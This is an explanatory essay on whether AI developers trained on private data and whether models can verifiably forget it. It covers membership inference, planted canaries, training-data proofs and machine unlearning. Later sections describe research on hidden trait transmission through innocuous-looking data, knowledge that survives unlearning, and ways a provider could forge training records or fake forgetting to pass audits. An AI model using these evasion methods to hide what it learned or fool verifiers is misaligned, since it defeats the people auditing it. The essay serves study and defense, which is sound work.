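In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it or obtain such data through queries must be insignificant, given all the means people are reasonably likely to use. A developer therefore can't show that a model is anonymous just because a few simple prompts failed to produce personal data. The opinion guides regulators and is not a court ruling.

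Courts have ruled differently on copyright. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, in a case against OpenAI. It found that both the lyrics a model outputs and those memorized in its weights can be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

In the same month as the Munich decision, the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' claim that Stability AI's image generator was itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The judge found that the model "does not itself store the data on which it was trained". Liu and colleagues, who include a copyright scholar, think the court might have decided differently if Getty had shown that the weights retained copies. Getty has taken the case to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

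The two rulings concern different models and different evidence, so they conflict less than they seem to. Some models have memorized some works, so a court can reasonably find a copy in one case and not in another. A court may also be able to avoid deciding whether a model contains a copy by looking only at its outputs. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for answers from Gemini that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

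Even the Munich court's view would help the lawyer only in part. Copyright protects the wording of the merger agreement but not the purchase price, which is a fact. If a model had memorized only the price, the lawyer would have to rely on the provider's contract or confidentiality law, and would first need evidence that the provider had trained on the agreement.

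## Can anyone show whether particular data was used in training?

In September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had reason to look for evidence of whether particular data was used in training. He and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, had spent months on a private project about the equations of fluid flow and had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. On September 7 they announced a result about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. The next day, OpenAI announced that its agents had used a similar method to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a far more famous question about fluids with friction.

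### Two disputes over unpublished work

Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. According to Buckmaster's account, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI's staff said that the model did not look up user data, but they did not answer when Buckmaster asked again about training. "I do not know whether our data was used," Buckmaster wrote, adding that this was not an accusation against anyone.

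OpenAI's first public answer, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. OpenAI said it could not "rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" of its products had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. The following evening, it told The New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system "in any way, including training".

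The second statement is firmer but covers less. It concerns one person, one product and two months, whereas the first concerned both mathematicians and everything they had ever done with OpenAI's products. The two months include mid-August, when Buckmaster says the decisive progress came, but the pair had worked on the problem for most of a year, so the statement leaves out many of their earlier drafts. It could be true for an ordinary reason, such as a training set that OpenAI finished collecting in June, but outsiders have no evidence for it beyond the company's own statement.

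De-identification doesn't help here either. It protects privacy by removing names and account details, but a mathematical idea is just as useful without its author's name.

Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* notes that it was unclear whether Buckmaster used Codex under an enterprise agreement or as an individual, which may determine whether OpenAI could train on the drafts.

The resemblance between the proofs does little to show whether OpenAI used the pair's work, because two groups that read the same papers may well arrive at similar proofs. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said at a press briefing that the company's model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. He also denied that the company had prompted its models with the pair's prompts or proofs. The Navier–Stokes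 proof did follow a similar method, but Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed that approach earlier, and Buckmaster and Alpöge had built on it too.

Later that month, a biologist raised the same worry about Anthropic. Anthropic had reported in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude found an unusual pattern of repeated DNA beside an enzyme, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The discovery of CRISPR, now the basis of gene editing, also began with someone noticing odd repeats in DNA.

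Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years without publishing. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026) reports that the team had regularly used Anthropic's models for three of those years and had entered important findings into them. Mestre feared that Anthropic might have trained later models on this information.

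Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). This denial is broader than OpenAI's because it isn't limited to one person or two months. But Anthropic's consumer terms let it train on chats when users agree, so no one can tell from the terms alone what data this model was trained on. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Mestre has decided to stop using Claude despite the denial.

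The idea could have reached Claude in other ways. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the underlying enzyme, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told The New York Times, "Many of us know about these systems." Neither dispute seems to have led to an outside audit of the training data.

### Testing a model for signs of a document

A model usually predicts a text a little better if it has trained on it. Membership inference is a statistical test that uses this difference to estimate whether a given item was in a model's training data. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the text and classifies it as training data if the score is good enough. But some text, such as standard contract clauses, is easy to predict even if the model never trained on it, so this version mostly separates easy text from hard text.

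A stronger version, called the likelihood ratio attack, corrects for how predictable each text is. The tester trains many reference models, some with the document and some without, and records how well each predicts it. The tester then compares the suspected model's score with both groups:

    ratio = Pr[score | trained with the document] / Pr[score | trained without it]

Suppose reference models that were not trained on the lawyer's merger agreement need an average of 2.50 bits per token to predict it, while those that were trained on it need 2.47. Within each group, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the suspected model needs 2.46 bits, that score is about 6.5 times as likely if the model was trained on the agreement as if it was not. A lawyer who initially put the chance of training at 1 percent should raise it to about 6 percent, which is too low to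 justify a lawsuit.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran this attack at an unusually large scale in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on text from the web, using more than 20 billion tokens for the reference models. The attack worked better than guessing, but its accuracy was limited in realistic settings. Given one text that the model had trained on and one that it hadn't, the attack would pick the one it had trained on less than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

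Its verdicts on individual texts were less reliable than that average suggests. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the data, and different choices can reverse the verdict on a text. Hayes and colleagues found that many verdicts were so unstable that they were statistically no better than a coin toss. A test that is right slightly more often than wrong across thousands of texts doesn't help the lawyer, who cares about one document.

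The attack would probably do no better on commercial models. Morris and colleagues extrapolated from their small models that most modern language models were trained on too much data for such a test to work on an average passage. To try the strong attack on OpenAI's newest model, an outsider would also have to train dozens of similar models, which would cost more than any mathematics department can afford.

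### Why a positive result is hard to interpret

Suppose Buckmaster found the money and the test came out positive. A court would want to know how often the same test comes out positive for models that never trained on the drafts. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that an outsider can't establish this false-positive rate. Measuring it directly would mean retraining OpenAI's model many times on the same data without the drafts, but the outsider doesn't know what the rest of the data was and couldn't pay for the training.

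As a shortcut, researchers have often tested methods for detecting training data on texts written after the developer stopped collecting data. The model can't have trained on those texts, so any positive result is false. But newer texts also differ from older ones in other ways, such as the events and dates they mention. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) examined eight published collections of test texts. Simple methods that used no information from any model separated the "trained" texts from the "untrained" ones better than the leading detection methods did. A high score on such a collection may therefore show only that a method can separate older texts from newer ones.

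For a fair comparison, Buckmaster would need texts with the same authors, subject and notation as the drafts, but which OpenAI had never had access to. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) offers a method for authors who have such texts. It combines weak signals from many passages and compares the collection suspected of being used in training with material the author held back. But people rarely choose at random what to share with an AI system. Mathematicians may paste in the arguments they are stuck on and leave out the easy ones, in which case the two collections would differ even if the model had been trained on neither.

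### Strings drawn by lot

Someone who plans ahead can avoid this problem by making the choice at random. The lawyer writes down 1,000 random strings, picks one at random to hide in the merger agreement before sending the agreement anywhere, and keeps the other 999 private. Later, a tester measures how well the suspected model predicts each string and ranks all 1,000. If the agreement wasn't used in the model's training, the planted string is equally likely to land in any position, so its chance of ranking first is exactly 1 in 1,000.

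Zhang and colleagues recommend this method, among others. It gives the missing false-positive rate without retraining the model or assuming anything about it or the rest of its data. Some of the strings may be easier to predict than others, but that doesn't bias the result, because every string had the same chance of being drawn. The same reasoning gives a probability of 0.01 for a place in the top ten.

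A third party should hold a sealed record of the draw, because a dishonest lawyer could otherwise run the test and then claim to have planted whichever string ranked first. The other strings must also stay secret. Each extra test adds to the chance of a false alarm. If a lawyer tests 20 unrelated models, there is about a 2 percent chance that at least one will rank the planted string first by luck.

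Several canaries provide much stronger evidence than one. If the lawyer plants a separately drawn string in each of ten agreements, the probability that three or more of the strings rank first by chance is about one in eight million.

The method often misses data that was used in training. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) planted artificial sentences in books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on those books. Existing tests couldn't detect medium-length sentences that appeared 100 times, but could detect longer ones that appeared 1,000 times, with a score of 0.75 on the scale above. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) looked for random-looking codes that already occurred in the training data of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model. They could reliably detect codes that occurred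 at least 90 times.

A string that appears once in one agreement would therefore probably leave no detectable trace, and the lawyer could conclude almost nothing from a middling rank. A law firm could improve its chances of detecting training by putting the same string in every prompt it sends for a year. Even then, software that removes duplicates or personal details might delete the string, which looks like a password, but keep the purchase price.

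Random wording is harder to filter out. If the lawyer finds ten places in the agreement where two phrasings work equally well and tosses a coin at each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions, and the one sent to the provider is the canary. *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) uses a related idea for large collections. The owner rewords every item several times, releases one version and keeps the others private, then checks whether the model predicts the released versions better than the private ones. This method detected four sets of test questions that had each appeared only once in the training data and made up less than 0.001 percent of it. The method worked because each set contained many questions, so tiny differences added up.

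All these tests also require the probabilities the model assigns to text the tester chooses. Commercial chat services commonly withhold these, so the provider would have to cooperate or give an auditor access.

Even with full access and a perfect canary, Buckmaster could have learned only whether OpenAI had trained on the drafts. The dispute is about whether the drafts helped produce the proof, and a document can be in a model's training data without being necessary for a particular result. Showing that the drafts mattered would require training a second model without them and repeating the search. The original search ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours and probably cost millions of dollars in computing. The outcome would also vary by chance, so one failure by the second model would not prove much.

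### What a provider could prove

Providers could produce better evidence than outsiders can, because they have the training data. The easiest step is to publish a commitment to the data, which is a single number computed from all the documents. The provider computes a fingerprint of each document, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps pairing the results until one number is left. Changing, adding or removing any document would change that number, so the provider can't edit the set of documents unnoticed after a dispute begins.

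The provider can show that a document is on the list by revealing the fingerprints needed to recompute the path from that document to the published number. For a list of a billion documents, the path has about 30 steps, so the proof fits in roughly a kilobyte. If the provider has sorted the list by fingerprint, it can also show that a document is not on it by revealing the two neighbouring entries the document would have fallen between. OpenAI and Anthropic would have wanted this second kind of proof.

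A commitment published in August could have supported OpenAI's denial, but each version of the model would have needed its own commitment. OpenAI began training the model on August 28 and moved its agents to a further-trained version while they were working on the problem. The fingerprints also match only exact copies, so a draft with its authors' names removed would appear to be missing.

A bigger gap is that a list can be genuine but incomplete. A provider could commit to one dataset and train on another. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the trainer give a verifier a full record of the run: the data in order, the settings, and copies of the weights saved at intervals, called checkpoints. The verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next and compares the results. They won't be identical,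 because different machines round numbers slightly differently, but they should be very close. The trainer also has to fix the random choices in advance, so that it can't search for an order of the data that hides something.

Repeating the whole training run would take as much computing as the original, so the verifier repeats only a sample of it. If a run has 1,000 intervals and the verifier repeats ten chosen at random, a trainer who cheated in one interval has a 99 percent chance of escaping detection. A single extra document might also shift the weights by less than the ordinary difference between two machines' results, so even repeating the right interval wouldn't expose it.

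Choi and colleagues add a check that takes less computation. Models predict a piece of data noticeably better just after training on it, then partly forget it. Comparing successive checkpoints can therefore reveal that a trainer listed data it never used, for example to exaggerate how much safety data it trained on. The check is less useful for Buckmaster's concern, which is data that a company used but left off the list.

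The verifier in this scheme sees the weights and all the training data. These are a provider's most valuable secrets, and the data may include other customers' documents. A provider might accept an auditor working on its premises, or train inside a trusted execution environment that signs a record linking the data to the finished weights. A third option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. For training, it would show that running the stated procedure on the committed data produces the committed weights. The verifier would learn nothing else about the data or weights and wouldn't need to repeat any training.

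A verifier can already check a proof of training quickly. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues describe Kaizen, whose proofs are 1.63 MB and can be checked in 130 milliseconds, however long the training run. Producing the proofs is much slower. For an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters that learns from 16 examples at a time, Kaizen needs about 15 minutes per training step, so a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years to prove. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports less than a second per step for a simpler network of the same size, using a graphics processor.

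Llama-3-8B, a small language model by current standards, has 800 times as many weights as either network, and each training step for such a model processes millions of tokens. Zero-knowledge proofs of a whole training run at the scale of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models would require enormous improvements on these figures.

### Data that arrives second-hand

Even if it became practical for a provider to prove exactly what data it trained on, that data could draw heavily on customers' conversations without containing anything customers wrote. A provider could have one model read its chat logs and write practice problems based on them, then train the next model on those problems. It could also train on summaries of conversations, or on the answers of an older model that had trained on the conversations directly. OpenAI's phrase "de-identified data derived from their usage" is broad enough to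 cover most of these methods, though OpenAI does not say in the post that it used any of them.

Canaries tend to get lost when a model turns private text into synthetic text. In *The Canary's Echo* (2025), Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues fine-tuned models on private text, had them write synthetic text, and then tried to work out from the synthetic text alone what had been in the private set. They did significantly better than guessing, so some traces of the private text remained. But canaries designed to stand out inside a model performed poorly, because a model asked to write ordinary text rarely produces gibberish. Canaries that began like ordinary text and ended in an unlikely way left clearer traces.

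Information can even pass through data that appears unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything besides numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards.

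When the researchers had other models inspect the data for signs of the trait, those models could not reliably find it. The effect seems to come from the weights. If two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's outputs on any subject tends to move its weights, and therefore its behavior, closer to the other's. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small training step. In their experiments, the effect mostly disappeared when the two models started from different weights.

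This leak is limited. A fondness for owls takes very little information to express, and the experiment doesn't show that lists of numbers could carry a purchase price or the steps of a proof. Those are much more likely to leak through ordinary summaries. But the result does mean that an auditor who finds nothing related to a customer's work in the training data can't conclude that the work had no influence.

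An auditor would instead have to trace where each item came from. For every document a model wrote, the auditor would have to find out what that model had trained on and what was in its context at the time, then do the same for any model that supplied its data. The trace would also have to include people. OpenAI says it began its effort on September 1 after hearing rumors that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and later realized that the rumors concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. So news of the pair's work influenced what OpenAI's agents worked on that week, but a complete and honest list of training data would not have mentioned it.

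## Can a trained model be made to forget, and can the forgetting be checked?

If a provider admitted that the merger agreement was in its training data, the lawyer would want it removed from the model as well as the files. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if its developer had never trained it on certain data.

### Retraining without the data

The surest way to do this is to discard the model and train a new one without the agreement, and researchers define success by comparison with that. Because training is partly random, exact unlearning requires that, for every possible model M,

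    Pr[unlearning produces M] = Pr[retraining without the data produces M]

According to *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025), an auditor generally can't check whether a model has forgotten data, because nobody knows what a model retrained without that data would be. A provider that had the retrained model could use it instead of the original.

Retraining a large model after every request would be very expensive. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule and colleagues (2019) proposed an exact method that takes less computation, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each without sharing information between them, and combines the models' answers. Within each shard, the developer adds the data one slice at a time and saves a copy of the weights before adding the next slice.

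A developer might split 1,000 documents into ten shards of 100, and each shard into five slices of 20. The developer trains one model per shard in five stages, using the first 20 documents, then the first 40, 60, 80 and 100. That makes 300 readings per model, or 3,000 for all ten. If the agreement is in the third slice of one shard, the developer returns to the copy of that shard's model saved after the second stage and repeats the last three stages without the agreement. This takes 59 + 79 + 99 = 237 readings, about 8 percent of the original work, and the agreement has had no effect on any of the remaining weights.

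The saving depends on the data being in one place. If the lawyer's twenty drafts had been spread randomly across the ten shards, about nine shards would contain at least one draft, and the developer would have to retrain nearly everything. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes the same problem when several people's requests arrive together. *Machine Unlearning: Solutions and Challenges* (2023) notes that accuracy can also suffer, because each model learns from only part of the data.

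The developer also has to choose this design before training. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that nobody can add it to an existing model such as Llama 3 405B. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) applies the idea to small add-on weights. This reduces the computation needed for retraining but can't remove anything the underlying model learned earlier.

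### Adjusting the weights instead

Approximate unlearning keeps the existing model and adjusts it until it resembles a retrained one. The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training changes the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a text. Gradient ascent changes them to increase the loss on the text to be forgotten. The loss has no upper limit, so a model that keeps going in this direction soon becomes useless for everything else. Most researchers therefore add a second term, which gives the method known as gradient difference:

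    total loss = −(loss on text to forget) + α × (loss on text to keep)

Here α sets how strongly training protects the rest of the model's knowledge.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as it takes effect. Let r be the probability the model now gives the text, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. NPO in effect multiplies each gradient ascent step by

    weight = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

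where β is a setting the developer chooses. At the start, r is 1 and so is the weight, which makes the first step ordinary gradient ascent. With β = 1, the weight has fallen to about 0.02 by the time the text is a hundred times less likely, so the model then changes very little.

Representation misdirection (RMU), which researchers designed to remove knowledge useful for building weapons, acts earlier in the model's computation. For text on the unwanted subject, training pushes the activations in a few chosen layers away from their usual values, while keeping the activations for other text unchanged. The later layers then receive scrambled activations when the unwanted subject comes up, so the model answers questions about it poorly.

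Gradient ascent and NPO train the model to make certain words less likely, and RMU disrupts the steps that lead to them. None of these methods locates a stored fact and erases it, so a model could satisfy any of these objectives by learning not to express a fact that its weights still contain.

### What the benchmarks measure

TOFU, one of the most widely used tests, consists of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, then typically try to make it forget 20 of the authors (400 questions). Because the authors are fictional, a model can learn about them only from this dataset, so researchers can also train a model on only the other 180 and use it as the standard for successful forgetting.

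MUSE uses news articles and books. The tester gives the model the beginning of an article and scores how closely its continuation matches the original, then asks questions about the content. MUSE also includes a membership inference test and checks whether the model still knows what it was meant to keep.

A model can pass such tests just by doing badly on the specific questions asked. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that rephrasing a question or putting five worked examples before it could raise an unlearned model's accuracy more than tenfold.

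In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) therefore tested the measures themselves. They trained 30 models on the facts to be forgotten and 30 on similar material that left those facts out, then checked how well each measure separated the two groups. They also compared about 400 unlearned models before and after quantization (storing each weight with fewer bits) and relearning (training again on the forgotten data). The table shows four of the 12 measures. A score of 1 is best, and in the first column 0.5 is no better than guessing.

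| Measure | What it captures | Separating the groups | Quantization | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | How little of an answer the model needs before it can finish it exactly | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | Whether the model finds the right answer likelier than wrong ones | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE | How much wording the model's answer shares with the right one | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
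| Min-K | Membership, judged from a text's least likely words | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

A low relearning score means that models that passed a measure recovered the knowledge faster than a model that never had it. Membership tests separated the two groups well, but just rounding the weights could reverse their results. This is a problem for using membership inference as evidence of deletion.

Dorna and colleagues also ranked eight unlearning methods. SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, came first with an overall score of 0.53, close to the 0.58 of a model never trained on the authors to be forgotten. NPO itself scored 0.15. Gradient difference suppressed the text so strongly that its privacy score was nearly zero, because unusually poor predictions on a text reveal that it was treated differently. But combining the scores differently produced a very different ranking, so SimNPO's first place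 is weak evidence that it is the best method.

### Bringing the knowledge back

Deeb and Roger (2024) provided the clearest early evidence that unlearning hides knowledge, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. They applied unlearning to a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of major events, then retrained the models on 628 of the facts and tested them on 157 others. Knowing the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so if the models recovered the 157 facts, those facts must still have been in the weights. The retrained models regained at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model had after the same training.

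The result was different for invented birthdays that the models had learned through fine-tuning. After unlearning by either gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the models recovered less than 35 percent. A model that had never seen the birthdays could score 31 percent after the same training, so the models had regained little or no knowledge of them. RMU did much worse. This is mildly encouraging for the lawyer, since providers may well use customers' conversations at this later stage of training. But TOFU and MUSE also insert their facts by fine-tuning, so they may make unlearning look more reliable than it is for knowledge from a model's main training.

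Another 2024 paper, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, showed that knowledge can return without further training. Models that had kept an average of 21 percent of the unwanted knowledge had 83 percent after the researchers rounded their weights to 4 bits. Unlearning often changes each weight only slightly, so rounding can erase the change. For example, a weight that moves from 0.42 to 0.44 still rounds to 0.4.

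Newer methods are designed to withstand such attacks. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains that after NPO, a small change to the weights is enough to undo the forgetting. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) addresses this by finding the small change that would undo the most forgetting and training the model to resist it.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tested SAM and several other unlearning methods by probing. They trained a small decoder at each layer to turn the activations directly into text, using 80 percent of the forgotten questions for training and the rest for testing. In one example, a Llama 2 model that had unlearned a set of news articles with NPO was asked when Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John's stag party. The model answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 produced the correct answer, 2005. The decoders also recovered substantial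 amounts of the forgotten articles, which is stronger evidence than a single year that could have been a lucky guess.

They also prove that this can happen in principle. A model's last step converts its final activations into a score for every token. If moving the activations in some direction raises all the scores equally, the model's choice of token stays the same, so information in that direction never shows up in the output, however much there is.

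Their own method, PARS, trains decoders like these during unlearning and penalizes the model whenever the decoders succeed. The table compares PARS with other methods on MUSE's news articles, before and after 75 steps of training on a small part of the forgotten text. Lower scores mean less knowledge.

| Method | Article text, before | Article text, after | Questions, before | Questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
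| No unlearning | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

PARS does best after the attack, but it hasn't removed everything that the attack can bring back. The paper says PARS cut the recovered article text by 61 percent compared with SAM, but the reduction calculated from the scores is 35 percent. Sampling repeatedly also worked as an attack. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each question, the leakage score was 80.6 for PARS, compared with 96.4 for the model before unlearning.

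The high scores for SimNPO and gradient difference call for some caution, because both models ended up reproducing the articles better than the original model had. The attack must have taught them some of the text as well as reviving what they had already learned. To separate the two effects, a tester has to run the same attack on a model that never saw the articles, and this comparison did not include one. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) includes such a model in its tests on TOFU. It also found that no model recovered anything when the attack used one common training algorithm, and that every model became useless when it used another. A developer who tried only those two could wrongly conclude that the unlearning was robust.

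Some methods have resisted relearning better. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes one for models that handle images. Retraining a model on 20 percent of the forgotten images raised its accuracy on questions about them only from 29.3 to 30.6 percent. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes a more general method, in which a new model with random starting weights learns to imitate the outputs of a model that has undergone unlearning. The new model relearns the forgotten material much more slowly, presumably because it copies the old model's outputs without copying the knowledge that remains hidden in its weights.

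Distillation seems the most promising of these approaches, but it requires training another model, which is much of the expense unlearning is supposed to avoid. Less thorough unlearning can be undone by accident. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) warns that fine-tuning an unlearned model for a harmless, unrelated task can bring the old knowledge back.

### Why the weights cannot prove it

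Any of these attacks could miss something, so an auditor would like to confirm from the weights themselves that the agreement is gone. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is impossible.

Their argument starts from the way models learn. Training uses small batches of documents. Each document has a gradient, a list of numbers that determines how training on it would change each weight, and only the average for the batch matters:

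    new weights = old weights − step size × average gradient of the batch

Different batches can have the same average gradient. In a model with a single weight, if the agreement's gradient is 2 and another document's is 4, a batch of the two has an average of 3. A batch of two other documents with gradients of 1 and 5 also has an average of 3, so it would move the weight by the same amount.

A provider that trained on the agreement can therefore edit its training records, replacing each batch that contained the agreement with one that didn't but would have had nearly the same effect. The altered record describes a training run that never used the agreement and ends with the weights the provider already has. Since the same weights fit both histories, no one can prove from the weights which one happened, and the provider could claim to have unlearned the agreement without changing them.

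The altered record can also pass an audit that repeats each step and allows for small rounding errors. Thudi and colleagues prove that suitable substitute batches almost certainly exist when batches are large enough. In an experiment with a small network that reads handwritten digits, they used batches of 1,000 images and found substitutes that reproduced the original step to within about one millionth. They conclude that an auditor has to check the procedure itself, including how the provider chose its batches and whether it ran the steps it reported.

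The weights can still show that unlearning failed. If the model prints the lawyer's 32-digit canary, the provider can't plausibly claim that other documents might have produced the same weights.

One might also object that exact unlearning is about probabilities, whereas the argument shows only that another history was possible. An altered record may contain a sequence of batches that random selection would almost never produce. But the auditor has only one set of weights and can't tell from it how likely that result was, just as you can't tell from one toss whether a coin is fair. The objection is a good reason to check how the provider selected its batches, as Thudi and colleagues recommend.

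### Faking the evidence

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, reply that forged records are easy to catch in practice. They repeated training steps for several kinds of network and measured how much the results varied between repeats. Existing forgeries often left errors several orders of magnitude larger than this variation, so an auditor who sets the tolerance no higher than the variation would reject them. Suliman and colleagues also conjecture that finding a perfect substitute made of valid data may be computationally infeasible.

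A provider can get around this defense by actually retraining. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, describe a provider that trains a new model using only permitted data, but picks batches whose effects resemble those of the deleted items. For example, it can replace each deleted picture of a cat with the most similar cat picture it still has. The provider really carries out every training step, so an auditor who repeats the steps finds no error.

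The same trick defeats backdoor checks, in which a data owner plants mislabeled examples before training and later tests whether the model still makes the planted mistakes. Zhang and colleagues worked with models that sort items into classes, where similar examples can teach a model much of what a deleted item would. The trick would probably be less useful, then, for retaining a purchase price that appears in only one document.

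Checks that rely on a model's answers are weaker still. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built two methods of faking forgetting in image classifiers. In the first, the provider adjusts only the last layer so that the model appears to have forgotten a whole class, such as one person's face. In the second, the provider leaves the model unchanged and adds a filter that recognizes the images it is supposed to forget and returns the kind of answer an unfamiliar image would get. The fakes passed output-based checks 97.0 and 97.7 percent of the time, respectively.

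Their alternative compares the activations inside the old and new models. If the unlearning was real, the activations for the deleted items should have changed more than those for similar items the model was meant to keep. This check rejected more than 99 percent of both fakes, and it classified genuine and fake cases correctly 98.9 percent of the time for classes and 94.9 percent for individual images. But the check depends on the auditor being able to run both models and get faithful readings of their activations. It also detects that something changed without establishing that the information is gone. A provider that knew about the check might train a model to pass it, though Zhou and colleagues argue that this would take a lot of resources.

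The strongest defense against all these tricks is to verify the computation. Zhang and colleagues describe two earlier designs by other groups. One runs the retraining inside a trusted execution environment, and the other produces a short cryptographic proof that the provider carried out the agreed procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes a system with three proofs, covering the original training, the unlearning, and the deleted item's absence from the remaining data.

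A provider can prove that it carried out the steps correctly and still have picked convenient batches, so the procedure also has to prevent it from choosing the batches. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a system for zero-knowledge proofs of unlearning, includes defenses against two ways of picking batches, one of which is to replace deleted items with their nearest neighbors.

These proofs require as much computation as proofs of training, which are still far from practical for large language models. Sharding would help, since the provider would have to prove that it retrained only one shard rather than the whole model. Trusted hardware is more practical, if the auditor trusts the chip. But neither kind of evidence would reveal whether the provider kept a copy of the old weights, or a second model that learned from the old one's answers, because both describe only the new model.

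### What a deletion request calls for

Bogen and colleagues argue that people use the word "unlearning" for two goals, removal and suppression. Removal eliminates the influence of particular training data on the weights, and in practice means retraining all or part of the model without that data. Suppression makes unwanted outputs less likely, through further training or through filters around the model. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU count as suppression when they come with no guarantee about what remains in the weights.

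A request to delete training data most directly calls for removal. Suppression only stops a model from mentioning the data. The model still retains and uses it, so suppression doesn't address a person's complaint that a company used their data without consent.

The EU's data protection law gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data, with exceptions. Bogen and colleagues say it is still debated whether this right extends to trained models, though machine learning researchers often assume it does. In 2019, the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain search results in the relevant countries but didn't necessarily require it to delete the underlying data. A regulator might similarly accept a model that suppresses the data, if the company had made a reasonable effort. Deadlines also favor suppression, because California gives businesses 45 days to answer a deletion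 request, or 90 with an extension, and few companies could retrain a large model for each request in that time.

Most of the merger agreement isn't personal data, so the lawyer would have to rely mainly on the provider's contract. If the contract promises only to "delete customer data", the parties could dispute whether that covers the model's weights. A requirement to withdraw the model or retrain it without the merger agreement would avoid that dispute.

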